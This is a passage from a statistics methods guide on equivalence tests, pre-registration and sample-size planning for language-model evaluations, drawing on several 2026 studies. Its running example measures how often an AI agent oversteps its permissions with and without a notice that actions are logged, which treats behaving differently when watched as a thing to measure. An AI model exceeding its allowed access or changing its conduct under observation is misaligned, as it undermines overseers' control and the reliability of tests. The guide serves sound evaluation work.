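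The effect estimated in a pilot is too noisy to set the threshold. In Cochran's pilot, the reorganized pages scored 7.11 and the original pages 6.56, a gain of 0.55 points. In the main study, which used a different model as judge, the gain was 0.01 points. Cochran justifies the 0.5-point margin as the largest acceptable loss, which is a valid reason, but also lists the margin as "fixed by the pilot", so the pilot's role in setting it is unclear.

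Relying on a pilot's effect can also leave a team without a usable sample size. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied whether people contribute less to a shared fund when one member of their group is labelled an AI. They registered a plan to calculate the sample size from the effects in a pilot. Those effects were close to zero, and detecting them would have taken an unrealistically large sample, so the researchers instead aimed for a sample that could detect a difference they considered meaningful.

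Mutzner and colleagues then added an equivalence test, which they had not registered, with a threshold of 5 tokens out of an endowment of 100. The data ruled out differences larger than about 4 tokens. They disclose all this, but a reader can still wonder whether they would have chosen 5 tokens if the data had ruled out only differences above 6. If they had registered the threshold at the start, they could have calculated the sample size from it, whatever the pilot showed.

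The entry should also describe how the team used the pilot. Vaccaro's template includes questions about how many prompt versions the researchers tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. A team can reasonably try fifteen versions of a notice, but if it registers the one that changed behaviour most, readers should expect a smaller effect in the main study than in the pilot.

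### Late thresholds and a misfiled plan

Bellibatlu and colleagues set their 0.02 threshold after seeing the first full judge's results, so they call it "declared" and not pre-registered. Before the full set of runs, they had recorded in one commit their outcome measure, estimation method, unit of analysis for individual judges and the rule that an effect is present if the confidence interval excludes zero. They added rules for multiple tests and minimum levels of accuracy in a second commit, about 70 minutes after saving the first full judge's results.

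The late threshold matters because the registered rule was almost certain to detect an effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that their measure has an expected value below zero whenever two wordings lead a judge to even slightly different patterns of answers. An effect of exactly zero was therefore implausible, and only the test against 0.02 could show whether the effect was large enough to matter.

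The result of that test depends on the threshold. Judging by the reported means and standard errors, a threshold of 0.01 would have given a meaningful loss on all four tasks, and a threshold of 0.03 on only one. Nothing suggests that Bellibatlu and colleagues chose 0.02 for its result, and one judge out of 25 would have been a poor guide to the pooled outcome, but readers have to trust them on this. For another late rule, which excluded judges that often gave contradictory answers to identical prompts, they reported results with and without it. They could have done the same for several thresholds.

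Zhang and Yang registered their tests but no equivalence margins. When a test found no significant effect, they calculated the narrowest margin that would contain the 90% interval. For example, they gave the old and new judges the same facts about each research proposal to test whether this would bring their scores closer together. The gap between the scores narrowed by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data ruled out a change of 0.143 or more.

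Zhang and Yang call these margins "exclusion bounds" and do not claim equivalence, because the margins come from the data. This wording is accurate and makes weak evidence easy to recognize. For one correlation, measured on 40 proposals, the bound was 0.41. Few researchers would call a correlation of 0.4 negligible, so the non-significant result is only weak evidence against a meaningful correlation.

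Cochran chose a margin before the data existed but registered an out-of-date draft of the plan. On 3 July 2026, Cochran locked the plan in Git and registered the study on the Open Science Framework, a public registry that does not let anyone replace a file after registration. The registered draft contained the same hypotheses as the final plan and the 0.5 margin, marked as provisional. It specified three runs of each question per condition, or 1,440 in total, whereas the final plan specified two, or 960. It also lacked the section on the pilot, with the power calculation that explained the reduction.

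An outsider can therefore confirm the margin from the registry but not the sample size. Cochran argues that fewer runs widen the confidence interval and so make the test harder to pass. That is true if the reduction is planned in advance, but a team that watches its results and stops at a favourable moment can make the test easier to pass. Only the Git record and the final plan, which Cochran deposited separately, show that the reduction came before the results. Cochran discloses the mistake, which a team can avoid by downloading its registration and comparing it with the locked file before the first run.

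### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Anyone can query a released model, so even a correct registration cannot rule out that the team had already tried the experiment in private. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop their method on current models and register it with precise criteria for which future models are eligible. The researchers then run the registered analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, which they could not have queried while tuning their prompt.

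Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a false effect when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or labelled the second day as lower in calories in at least 53% of cases. They then checked whether the same combination produced a false effect on the next model.

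The false effect failed to carry over in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets, about 73% in each. The rate was still at least 60% when the simulated researcher strategically chose the most promising combination. In Thomas and colleagues' own registered test, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared on the next model. Genuine effects carried over about as often as they reappeared when the same model was measured again. During the study period, a researcher would have waited an average of 14.5 days for an eligible model.

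The rate of about 73% should be compared with the overall results. In the diet task, 44 of the 184 valid results (24%) reached 53%. Combinations that had produced a false effect on one model did so again on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%). Selecting a successful combination therefore gave almost no advantage on the next model, which is the method's purpose. But about a quarter of results still passed, because 53% is a low threshold with only 100 pairs of days. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for significance in a one-sided test. Waiting for a new model thus prevents tuning but does not correct a lax decision rule.

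The method suits claims about language models in general. It is less useful to a team that must evaluate one agent before deploying it, like the team in the 60-task example. That team could get some of the same protection by registering its plan first and having someone else write the 60 tasks afterwards, so that it could not tune the notice to them.

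## Testing results against the threshold

After the last run, the team in the 60-task example has two violation rates and wants to claim that the logging notice changes the rate by less than 5 points. An ordinary significance test cannot support this claim because it starts by assuming no difference, which favors a team that hopes to find none. Fitzgerald (2024) points out in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* that such a team is more likely to get the result it wants if its sample is small or its data are noisy. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is at least as large as the threshold, and the team needs precise data to reject that assumption.

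Fitzgerald also reran the analyses behind 135 claims of "no effect" in the abstracts of 81 articles from five leading economics journals. Equivalence tests then compared the estimates with generous margins, either 0.2 standard deviations or a correlation of 0.1. Between 37% and 63% of the estimates failed, depending on the margin and the method of averaging. The typical researcher in an accompanying survey considered a failure rate of 11% to 13% acceptable.

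### Two one-sided tests and one interval

The standard equivalence test comes from drug research, where studies often have to show that two formulations of a drug deliver about the same amount to the bloodstream. Researchers used to test for a difference at the 5% level and, if they found none, check that the study had an estimated power of 80%. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, compared this practice with two one-sided tests (TOST), which test the margin directly. According to Fitzgerald, Schuirmann showed that TOST often has more power and controls false claims better.

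The claim that the notice's true effect lies between −5 and 5 points can be false in two ways, and TOST treats each as a null hypothesis:

- The true difference is −5 points or lower.
- The true difference is 5 points or higher.

Suppose the team had run 700 tasks instead of 60, and 141 of them (20%) were discordant. On 74 of these the agent overstepped its permissions only with the notice, and on 67 only without it. The observed difference is 7 tasks in 700, or 1 point. In a paired design with yes-or-no outcomes, the standard error depends on the share of discordant tasks (0.201), the observed difference (0.01) and the number of tasks:

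√((0.201 − 0.01²) ÷ 700) = 0.017, or 1.7 points.

The team then measures how far its estimate is from each end of the margin, in standard errors:

- From −5: (1 + 5) ÷ 1.7 = 3.5 standard errors above.
- From 5: (5 − 1) ÷ 1.7 = 2.4 standard errors below.

A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when this distance is more than 1.645. The p-values are about 0.0002 and 0.009, so the team can reject both a fall of 5 points and a rise of 5 points, and can call the effect negligible.

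Both tests must reject because each rules out large effects in only one direction. If the notice had raised violations by 20 points, the test against −5 would still have rejected. Running two tests does not require a correction to the error rate. Suppose the true difference is exactly 5 points, so any claim of equivalence is false. The test against 5 will wrongly reject in 5% of studies. The team can claim equivalence only if the test against −5 also rejects, so it will make a false claim in at most 5% of studies.

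A confidence interval gives the same decision. The test against −5 rejects when the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors is above −5, and the test against 5 rejects when the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is below 5. Both reject exactly when the range within 1.645 standard errors of the estimate lies entirely inside the margin. This range is the 90% confidence interval, because 5% of the area under a normal curve lies beyond 1.645 standard errors on each side. For the 700 tasks, it runs from about −1.8 to 3.8. A team that wanted a 1% error rate would use a 98% interval by the same reasoning.

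The distance from zero to the further end of the interval, here 3.8 points, is the narrowest symmetric margin that the data would have supported. A reader who thinks that 4 points would matter can therefore see that the test would have passed with that margin, though it would have failed with a margin of 3.

Suppose the rates differ by one task, or 1.7 points, on the actual 60 tasks. If 20% of tasks are discordant, the 90% interval runs from about −7.8 to 11.2. A one-task difference requires an odd number of discordant tasks, but having 11 or 13 instead of 12 moves each end of the interval by less than half a point. Neither test rejects, so the result is inconclusive. Even with no observed difference, the interval would extend about 9.5 points either way, so the study cannot demonstrate equivalence at this level of disagreement.

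### Four verdicts

An equivalence test can show that a difference is negligible, but a failed one does not show whether a difference exists or matters. The team therefore also checks whether the interval excludes zero and whether it lies wholly beyond the threshold. The examples below use the 5-point threshold and assume that about 20% of tasks are discordant.

| Verdict | Where the interval lies | Example (90% interval) |
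|---|---|---|
| A difference that matters | Wholly above 5 or wholly below −5 | 700 tasks, observed difference 9 points: 6.3 to 11.7 |
| A real but negligible difference | Wholly between −5 and 5, without zero | 2,000 tasks, observed difference 3 points: 1.4 to 4.6 |
| No difference that matters | Wholly between −5 and 5, with zero inside | 700 tasks, observed difference 1 point: −1.8 to 3.8 |
| Inconclusive | Across 5, across −5 or across both | 60 tasks, observed difference 1.7 points: −7.8 to 11.2 |

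(The usual two-sided test against zero corresponds to a 95% interval, which is a little wider. In the example with 2,000 tasks it also excludes zero.)

If a difference is negligible, the team can plan its staffing from tests that include the notice, whether or not the difference is real. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, suggest keeping the test against zero mainly when the threshold might change. If each violation took three hours of work, the threshold would fall to 1.7 points. A 3-point effect that had been negligible might then be important, and it would help to know already that violations rise.

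A given design may rule out some verdicts. With 700 tasks, an observed difference must exceed about 3.3 points to be statistically significant but fall below about 2.2 points to pass the equivalence test. No result can do both, so the team could never conclude that a difference is real but negligible. That verdict would require more than about 1,040 tasks.

The verdict readers most often get wrong is a significant difference whose interval crosses the threshold. Suppose 12 of the 60 tasks are discordant, and on 10 of those the agent oversteps only with the notice. The difference of 13 points is significant (p = 0.04), and the equivalence test fails. The notice raises violations in this example, but the study can't establish that it raises them by at least 5 points, because the 90% interval runs from 4.3 to 22.4. A rise of 4.5 points, which the team would disregard, is still compatible with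 the data. Isager and Fitzgerald call combining a significant difference with a failed equivalence test a common but flawed way to show that an effect is large enough to care about.

### Minimum-effect, non-inferiority and three-sided tests

To show that a difference matters, a team needs a minimum-effect test, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is no larger than the threshold. In the 60-task example, at least 11 of the 12 discordant tasks would have to point the same way, compared with 10 for ordinary significance. In a study of 700 tasks, the observed difference would have to be at least about 7.7 points, which is 1.645 standard errors above the 5-point threshold. A difference of 3.3 points would be enough to reject the null hypothesis of no difference.

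This test suits a claim that would justify an expensive response, such as withdrawing an agent. It is also useful in very large studies. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that variables in large datasets are often weakly related for reasons of no theoretical interest, so a test against zero will reject the null hypothesis even if the researchers' hypothesis is wrong. Much the same is probably true of language models, because almost any change to the instructions changes some outputs. With enough tasks, a team could find a statistically significant effect of adding a blank line to the prompt.

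Researchers who run both a minimum-effect test and an equivalence test will eventually get a clear answer if they can keep enlarging the sample, unless the true difference is exactly at the threshold. In that case both null hypotheses are true, so any rejection is an error, however large the sample. If the true difference is merely close to the threshold, researchers need a very large sample to determine which side it is on.

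Many changes to an agent can do harm in only one direction. Suppose the team wants to remove the notice to save tokens and would welcome a fall in violations. It can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the new version isn't worse than the old one by the threshold or more. This is the half of the equivalence test that guards against harm, and Cochran used it for the reorganized wiki pages. If the interval for the change in the violation rate ran from −12 to 3 points, the equivalence test would fail and the non-inferiority test would pass. The non-inferiority test also needs fewer observations, because only one test has to reject instead of two. The team has to choose the direction before seeing the data, since afterwards it could test against whichever end of the margin the interval happened to miss.

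A non-inferiority test is the wrong choice when errors in both directions matter. The team in the running example wants to know whether its tests predict the workload in deployment. A notice that cut violations by 12 points would make the agent look much safer in tests than it is in use, so the team registered a threshold in each direction.

For teams that want to allow for all the possible conclusions at once, the statisticians Goeman, Solari and Stijnen proposed the three-sided test in 2010. It asks whether the true difference is below the margin, inside it or above it. Isager and Fitzgerald illustrate it with a company that tries out a sales tactic and regards a change of $10,000 in a branch's monthly sales as the smallest that matters. The company will ban the tactic if it reduces sales by more than that, require it if it increases them by more, and leave the choice to its branches if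 the effect is in between. With a standard error of $3,000, the results could be:

| Observed change in monthly sales | Interval that decides | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +$18,000 | 95%: $12,100 to $23,900 | Require the tactic |
| +$4,500 | 90%: −$400 to $9,400 | Leave it to the branches |
| −$15,500 | 95%: −$21,400 to −$9,600 | Inconclusive |
| −$7,500 | 90%: −$12,400 to −$2,600 | Inconclusive |

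The three-sided test uses a 90% interval for equivalence but a 95% interval for a difference that matters. If the true effect is negligible, a team can wrongly declare either an important rise or an important fall. With a 90% interval, each error could have a 5% chance, for a total of up to 10%. A 95% interval halves each chance. For the $15,500 loss, the 90% interval, from about −$20,400 to −$10,600, lies wholly beyond the threshold, but the 95% interval does not, so the test does not show that the loss matters.

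In the 60-task example, the team registered the 90% interval for both purposes, which is slightly more lenient than the three-sided test. If the true effect were a rise of 5 points, the estimate would have to be wrong by almost 20 points to suggest an important fall, so the total error rate is barely above 5%. With 12 discordant tasks, both rules lead to the same verdict for every possible result. The error rate approaches 10% only when the threshold is small compared with the standard error. A team writing a new plan should still use the 95% interval, since it has little downside and avoids the need for this explanation.

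Fitzgerald argued in May 2024 that researchers should replace the ordinary test against zero with the three-sided test, because using the ordinary test alongside an equivalence test sacrifices either power or error control. By December, Isager and Fitzgerald argued, citing Goeman and colleagues, that researchers can add a test against zero to the three-sided test without losing either. Zero only divides the negligible range into small falls and small rises. They still want researchers to report the comparison with the threshold first.

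In their example, the company keeps collecting data after an inconclusive result until it gets a conclusive one. A team that does the same should plan for it, because testing repeatedly with an unadjusted interval produces false verdicts more often than the stated 5%.

### The Bayesian region of practical equivalence

Bayesian analysis has a similar procedure. The researcher combines the data with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible difference was before the study, to get a posterior distribution. The highest density interval is the range that contains a chosen share of the posterior and in which every value is more plausible than any value outside it. If this interval lies inside the region of practical equivalence, another name for the equivalence margin, the researcher concludes that the difference is negligible.

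*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that the procedure gives the same verdicts as TOST when the prior is completely flat and the intervals have the same width. But TOST limits how often a method will make false claims over many studies, while a posterior gives the probability that a conclusion is true in this study, if the prior is right. With a flat prior, the probability that the notice's effect is within 5 points is 99% after the study of 700 tasks and about 59% after the study of 60.

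The main practical difference is that researchers can use earlier evidence. Suppose the team has tested similar notices on other agents and found effects centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. Combining this prior with the 60-task result narrows the 90% interval from between −7.8 and 11.2 to between −4.0 and 4.7, so the effect counts as negligible under the registered threshold. However, the prior alone had a 90% interval from −4.9 to 4.9, so the effect would have counted as negligible before the team ran any tasks. With a prior standard deviation of 6 points, the combined interval runs from −6.0 to 7.7 and the result is inconclusive.

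Basing the prior on earlier agents is legitimate if those agents really are comparable, but the plan must include the prior and the reasons for it, and the report should show the result under other reasonable priors. Otherwise, a team could conclude equivalence only because it chose a prior that favored it.

The Bayesian procedure does not determine how wide the interval should be. Lakens notes that Kruschke, who proposed the procedure, uses 95%, while McElreath has suggested 67%, 89% and 97% because prime numbers are easy to remember. Lakens sees two principled solutions, which are to work out how often the decision rule would produce false claims, usually by simulation, or to publish the whole posterior and make no claim. A team deciding whether to release an agent will usually need the error rates, which are easier to get from TOST.

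### A 5-point margin with eight training runs

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) tests whether a common form of additional training damages skills that a language model already has. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model to prefer one answer over another in pairs of answers about company filings, then compared its accuracy with the starting model's on three tasks of 160 questions each. Because training involves random choices, Yuan repeated it with eight seeds (numbers that determine those choices).

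A task counted as preserved only if the 90% intervals for variation between seeds and between questions both lay within 5 points of zero. At least seven of the eight runs also had to be within 5 points of the starting accuracy.

| Task | Change in accuracy | 90% interval, seeds | 90% interval, questions | Runs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three facts from a filing | −0.55 | −2.07 to 0.98 | −1.80 to 0.86 | 8 of 8 |
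| Writing a structured request to a tool | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Sorting a query into one of five categories | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

Extraction shows no average change that matters. Sorting shows a loss that matters, since both intervals lie far below −5. Tool requests got worse, and the study can't rule out an average loss of 5 points.

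The tool-request task shows why Yuan needed two intervals. Across the eight runs, the trained models gave 45 wrong answers where the starting model had been right, and 28 of those came from five questions. The results vary little between seeds because the runs all fail on the same questions. The task would have passed if Yuan had considered only the variation between seeds. But a different set of 160 questions might contain more or fewer difficult ones, and running more seeds would not reduce that uncertainty.

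Eight seeds are plenty to establish a 30-point loss on the sorting task, even though accuracy after training ranged from 49% to 77%. For extraction, they support a claim about the average over training runs, which is less informative for someone who will train only one model. The changes in individual runs had a standard deviation of 2.28 points. If the changes are normally distributed, a ninth run would, with 90% confidence, change accuracy by between about −5.1 and 4.0 points, so a single run could lower accuracy by slightly more than the margin allows.

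Two of the eight seeds also added little new evidence, because Yuan had already run them in a pilot before freezing the plan and the training is fully deterministic. All three verdicts stay the same without those two seeds. Yuan recorded the plan in local commits in June 2026 but did not publish the repository until October, so outsiders cannot confirm that the margin preceded the results. Yuan chose the margin by judgement, partly to give the test high power.

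The plan did not specify whether a drop of exactly 5 points counted as within 5 points. In one run, accuracy on tool requests fell by exactly that much, or 8 questions out of 160, and Yuan counted it as within the limit. A strict reading would leave only six runs within the limit, so the task would have failed that condition as well. Results on the boundary are quite likely when the outcome is a count out of 160, and specifying "less than 5" or "5 or less" in the plan removes the ambiguity.

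The scoring rule affected the results more than any choice of interval. At an intermediate stage of training, average extraction accuracy was 62% under strict matching, because the model had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and 99% under a rule that treated the two as the same. Yuan noticed this in the pilot and committed to the more tolerant rule before the main runs. In an equivalence test using the strict rule, the change in answer format would have looked like a collapse in accuracy.

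### A 5-point margin across ten models

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) applies the same margin to paired yes-or-no outcomes, as in the running example. Ten models answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. Each comparison uses up to 200 collections and changes one feature of the agent's starting point. An effect counts as detected if its 95% interval excludes zero and an exact test is significant after a correction for multiple tests. It counts as equivalent to zero if its 90% interval lies within 5 points of zero. Before the main runs, Xiao and Yu fixed these rules in an internal record rather than a public registry.

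They report equivalence results for three comparisons:

| What changed | Outcome | Detected | Equivalent | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the documents, with all of them supplied in full | Agent adopts the wrong answer | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Whether earlier work is described as the agent's own or someone else's | Agent switches to a productive search strategy | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Whether the user suggests a wrong answer | Agent answers correctly | 6 | 2 | 1 |

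The last row covers nine models because one was excluded for giving too many empty responses. Of the 29 results, 7 were detected, 19 were equivalent and 3 were neither. A paper that reported only significance would have combined the last two groups into 22 cases of "no effect".

The inconclusive result with the widest interval is for Qwen3-Next and the description of earlier work. The estimate is −8.0 points, with a 95% interval from −15.6 to −0.3. The interval narrowly excludes zero, but the exact test gives p = 0.056 even before correction, so the effect does not count as detected. Approximate intervals and exact tests can disagree in this way near the cut-off, and Xiao and Yu avoided the problem by requiring both to indicate an effect. They correctly state that no model shows a detected effect, but the data for this model are compatible with an effect three times the margin.

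Claude Sonnet 5 missed equivalence by 0.05 points. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the 90% interval for the change in its accuracy ran from a loss of 1.00 point to a gain of 5.05, crossing the margin only on the side where the wrong suggestion improves accuracy. Xiao and Yu kept to their rule and reported the result as not equivalent. Sonnet 5 would have passed easily if they had registered a non-inferiority test, on the reasonable view that only a loss of accuracy is worrying.

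Xiao and Yu's rule has no minimum-effect test, so "detected" means only that an effect differs from zero. Readers can add such a test by checking whether the whole reported 95% interval lies above 5 points, the margin they set for equivalence. All six detected losses of accuracy after a wrong suggestion are clearly larger than 5 points. In another comparison, the agent starts with a record of ten steps of either fruitless or neutral work. The fruitless record made eight of nine models less likely to switch strategy, but the whole interval lies above 5 points for only three of them (Claude Opus 5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next). For GPT-5.6 Luna the effect is 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 7.2, so it differs from zero, but the data don't settle whether it exceeds 5 points.

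Xiao and Yu also avoided a flaw in the simple standard error formula. For several models, all 200 pairs had the same outcome under both conditions. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval of no width, which would prove equivalence with any margin and any number of tasks. They instead used Robert Newcombe's method, which allows for the possibility that discordant pairs exist but did not appear in the sample, and gives a 95% interval from −1.9 to 1.9 points. A team that expects few discordant tasks should specify this kind of interval in its plan.

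Equivalence on one outcome does not establish equivalence on another. When GPT-5.6 Luna received all the documents in full, their order changed how often it adopted the wrong answer by 1 percentage point, well within the margin. But it gave the correct answer 125 times out of 200 with the misleading document first and 141 times with the correct document first, a difference of 8 percentage points. In most of the remaining cases it did not choose either answer, which does not count as adopting the wrong one. Xiao and Yu report these counts and caution that a low rate of wrong answers does not necessarily mean high accuracy.

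## Calculating the smallest effect a planned sample can detect

The team in the 60-task example can calculate its minimum detectable effect (MDE) before the first run, when it can still change the design.

### One pair of runs per task

A true difference of 1.96 standard errors, the cut-off for significance at the 5% level, would produce a significant result only about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So the MDE is:

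(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the multiplier rises to about 3.2.

The standard error comes from the task-by-task differences. A task scores 1 if the agent oversteps its permissions only with the notice, −1 if it does so only without the notice, and 0 if the outcomes match. Squaring these scores turns every discordant task into a 1, so the average square is the discordant share. The variance is this share minus the square of the true difference. With 20% of tasks discordant and a true difference of 5 points, that is 0.20 − 0.0025, and the second term is small enough to ignore. The standard error is then roughly the square root of the discordant share divided by the number of tasks:

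√(0.20 ÷ 60) = 0.058, or 5.8 points.

MDE = 2.8 × 5.8 = about 16 points.

This approximation works well for large effects. The exact test that the team registered has about 78% power to detect a true difference of 16 points. For a true difference of 5 points, the approximation gives 14% power and the exact test about 8%, because exact tests are conservative when few tasks are discordant.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of tasks that the team would need to detect a 5-point difference:

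2.8² × 0.20 ÷ 0.05² = 627, or about 630 tasks.

Ruling out a difference of 5 points takes a separate calculation, because both one-sided tests have to reject. Each has a cut-off of 1.645 standard errors. If the true difference is zero, either test may fail, so the team has to divide its 20% risk of failure between them. Each test then needs 90% power, which adds 1.282 standard errors:

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.20 ÷ 0.05² = 685 tasks.

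A sample of 685 would also have about 83% power to detect a true difference of 5 points, so one study could serve both purposes.

These two calculations assume convenient true effects, 5 points for the test of a difference and zero for the test of equivalence. If the notice raises violations by 2 points, its effect is negligible but only 3 points from the margin, and the team needs twice as many tasks to show that it is negligible as it would if the effect were zero.

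| Claim the team wants to support | True difference | Tasks for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| The notice has some effect | 5 points | 630 |
| The effect is smaller than 5 points | 0 points | 685 |
| The effect is smaller than 5 points | 2 points | 1,370 |
| The effect is larger than 5 points | 8 points | 1,370 |
| The effect is larger than 5 points | 10 points | 495 |

Every number in the last column is proportional to the discordant share, so each would halve if only 10% of tasks were discordant. The MDE is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks, and reducing it from 16 points to 5 takes more than ten times as many.

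### Why repeated runs are not extra tasks

If the team cannot write 630 tasks, it could run each of its 60 tasks ten times under both conditions, but those 600 pairs of runs would usually give a much less precise estimate of the notice's average effect than 600 tasks would. The notice may make a large difference on a task that gives the agent a reason to open a private file and none on a task that does not. Ten pairs of runs on one task measure the effect on that task more precisely, but they provide no information about tasks the team did not write.

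The variance of the estimated effect therefore has two parts:

variance = B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × k)

Here n is the number of tasks and k is the number of pairs of runs per task. B is the variance of the true effect across tasks, and W is the variance of a single pair's result around its task's true effect. Running more pairs per task reduces W ÷ (n × k) but leaves B ÷ n unchanged, so the standard error cannot fall below √(B ÷ n).

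The benefit of repeats depends on how the variance divides between B and W. The table gives the MDE for 60 tasks when 20% of single pairs are discordant.

| Pairs of runs per task | B is 20% of the variance | B is 50% | B is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 points | 16.2 points | 16.2 points |
| 3 | 11.0 | 13.2 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| No limit | 7.2 | 11.4 | 14.5 |

No number of repeats brings the MDE down to 5 points in any of these cases. With 600 different tasks and one pair of runs on each, which takes as many runs as ten repeats, the MDE would be about 5.1 points.

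Evan Miller described this way of planning a language-model evaluation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). His worked example calculates how many questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference between two models. If the true differences between the models have a variance of 1/9 across questions and there is no run-to-run noise, the formula gives 2.8² × (1/9) ÷ 0.03², or about 970 questions. Many agent evaluations still have fewer than a tenth as many tasks.

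The intraclass correlation, B ÷ (B + W), describes how the variance is divided. It is 1 if every repeat of a task gives the same difference and 0 if the effect is the same on all tasks. Dividing the number of pairs of runs by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1) × the intraclass correlation, gives the number of independent pairs they are equivalent to.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) reports design effects from 2.4 to 12.4 in an experiment where seven models corrected flawed R scripts. The models received the requested changes either as a plain list or as comments attached to the relevant lines. With 36 scripts and 13 repeats, each model had 468 pairs of runs. For the length of Claude Sonnet's answers, those 468 pairs were worth about 45 independent ones.

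The largest design effect was for the correctness of the model qwen3-coder, where 468 pairs gave about as much information as 38 independent pairs, hardly more than the number of scripts. The attached comments made no difference on scripts of up to 100 lines, but they raised the share of correct runs by 83 points on scripts of 500 to 1,000 lines. When the effect varies this much between scripts, a thirteenth run of the same script adds almost no information. The MDE for this model's correctness was 21 points. Treating all 468 pairs as independent would have given an MDE of about 6 points.

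Lamberti had made that mistake when planning the study. A pilot calculation gave 92 runs per condition as enough to test correctness, so 468 looked like more than enough. But the calculation treated pairs as independent. Lamberti now states that it does not apply to the final analysis and that no calculation determined the number of scripts. Lamberti also uses slightly larger multipliers than 2.8, because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of its own variability. The multiplier is 2.88 for 36 tasks, 2.97 for 18 and about 3.5 for six.

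Psychologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) lists it as a common failure in studies of language models. Lin asks researchers to define the unit of analysis in advance and to report the number of independent groups and the intraclass correlation.

### When the unit is something else

Sometimes the random assignment determines the unit of analysis. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (2026) tested whether two models write more similar programs from a psychological theory when it is written as explicit instructions than when it is written in ordinary prose. The study made 320 calls to the models, divided into 16 blocks of 20, and made one random draw per block to decide which half received the instructions and which the prose, so Panossian gives the effective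 sample size as 16. By the normal formula, a one-sided test on 16 blocks has at least 80% power only for differences of about 0.6 standard deviations of the block results or more, however many calls each block contains.

Tasks can also be too similar to count separately. Lamberti generated the 36 scripts from templates, and many share most of their lines. Only 26 of the 129 comments have distinct wording. Lamberti therefore limits the conclusions to scripts that these templates can produce. In the running example, suppose the 60 tasks were five variants each of 12 scenarios, and the effects on variants of the same scenario had a correlation of just 0.1. The design effect would be 1.4, so the 60 tasks would give about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the MDE would rise to about 19 points.

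In other cases, repeats are all a team needs. If a company's agent will only ever perform the same 60 tasks, there are no other tasks to generalize to, so B drops out of the formula and the team can reach any precision by running the tasks more often. The claim then covers only those 60 tasks.

### A simulation that contradicts its own conclusion

When the formula seems too crude, a team can simulate its study thousands of times and count how often the test detects the simulated effect. Khatri (2026) did this in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* for a comparison of three ways to give a coding agent background information about a project. The larger of the two experiments used 17 programming tasks with three repeats under each condition. In the simulation, this design detected a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, so its MDE at 80% power was above 30 points. Detecting a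 10-point difference with the same power would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri then writes that adding repeats "barely helps", because variation between tasks dominates. But in the figures quoted in support, the power to detect a 15-point difference rises more than fourfold, from 13% to 58%, when the repeats go from 3 to 10. The paper does not explain the conflict.

The variance formula shows how far apart the two statements are. Power is 13% when the true difference is about 0.83 standard errors and 58% when it is about 2.16, so raising power from 13% to 58% would require the standard error to shrink by a factor of 2.6. Going from 3 to 10 repeats divides the run-to-run part of the variance by 3.3. Even with no variation between tasks, that would shrink the standard error by a factor of only 1.8 and raise power to about 33%. If variation between tasks made up half of the variance of a single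 pair, power would rise to just 15%, which would fit the words "barely helps".

The normal formula is too rough with 17 tasks to prove that 58% is wrong. Still, a rise anywhere near that size requires almost all of the noise to come from run-to-run variation, and Khatri concludes the opposite. One possible explanation is that the simulation gave every task the same effect, which would make B zero and repeats nearly as helpful as new tasks. The paper describes varying the true difference and the number of tasks, but does not mention varying the effect from task to task.

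Khatri's advice to add tasks may well be right. On most of the real tasks, the agent either passed every run or failed every run, whatever information it had, so a tenth run would add little. But the rise from 13% to 58% is not evidence for the advice. A team that runs its own simulation should let the effect differ between tasks and check one or two results against the formula.

### Verdicts that no data could produce

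Low power means a study will probably miss a real effect. Some designs are worse because no possible result would count as a success.

Asjad (2026) unintentionally registered one in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*. Asjad studied how a language model chooses names when it tidies up program text that other software has reconstructed from a compiled program. For each function, the study compared the names the model chose from the intact text with those it chose after the existing names were scrambled. The plan required p < 0.05 on five functions in a signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones.

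The most extreme possible result is for all five differences to point the same way. If scrambling has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the chance of this is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. This is the smallest possible p-value, so no data could have met the criterion, which Asjad calls a defect in the pre-registration. With six functions, it would be 0.031.

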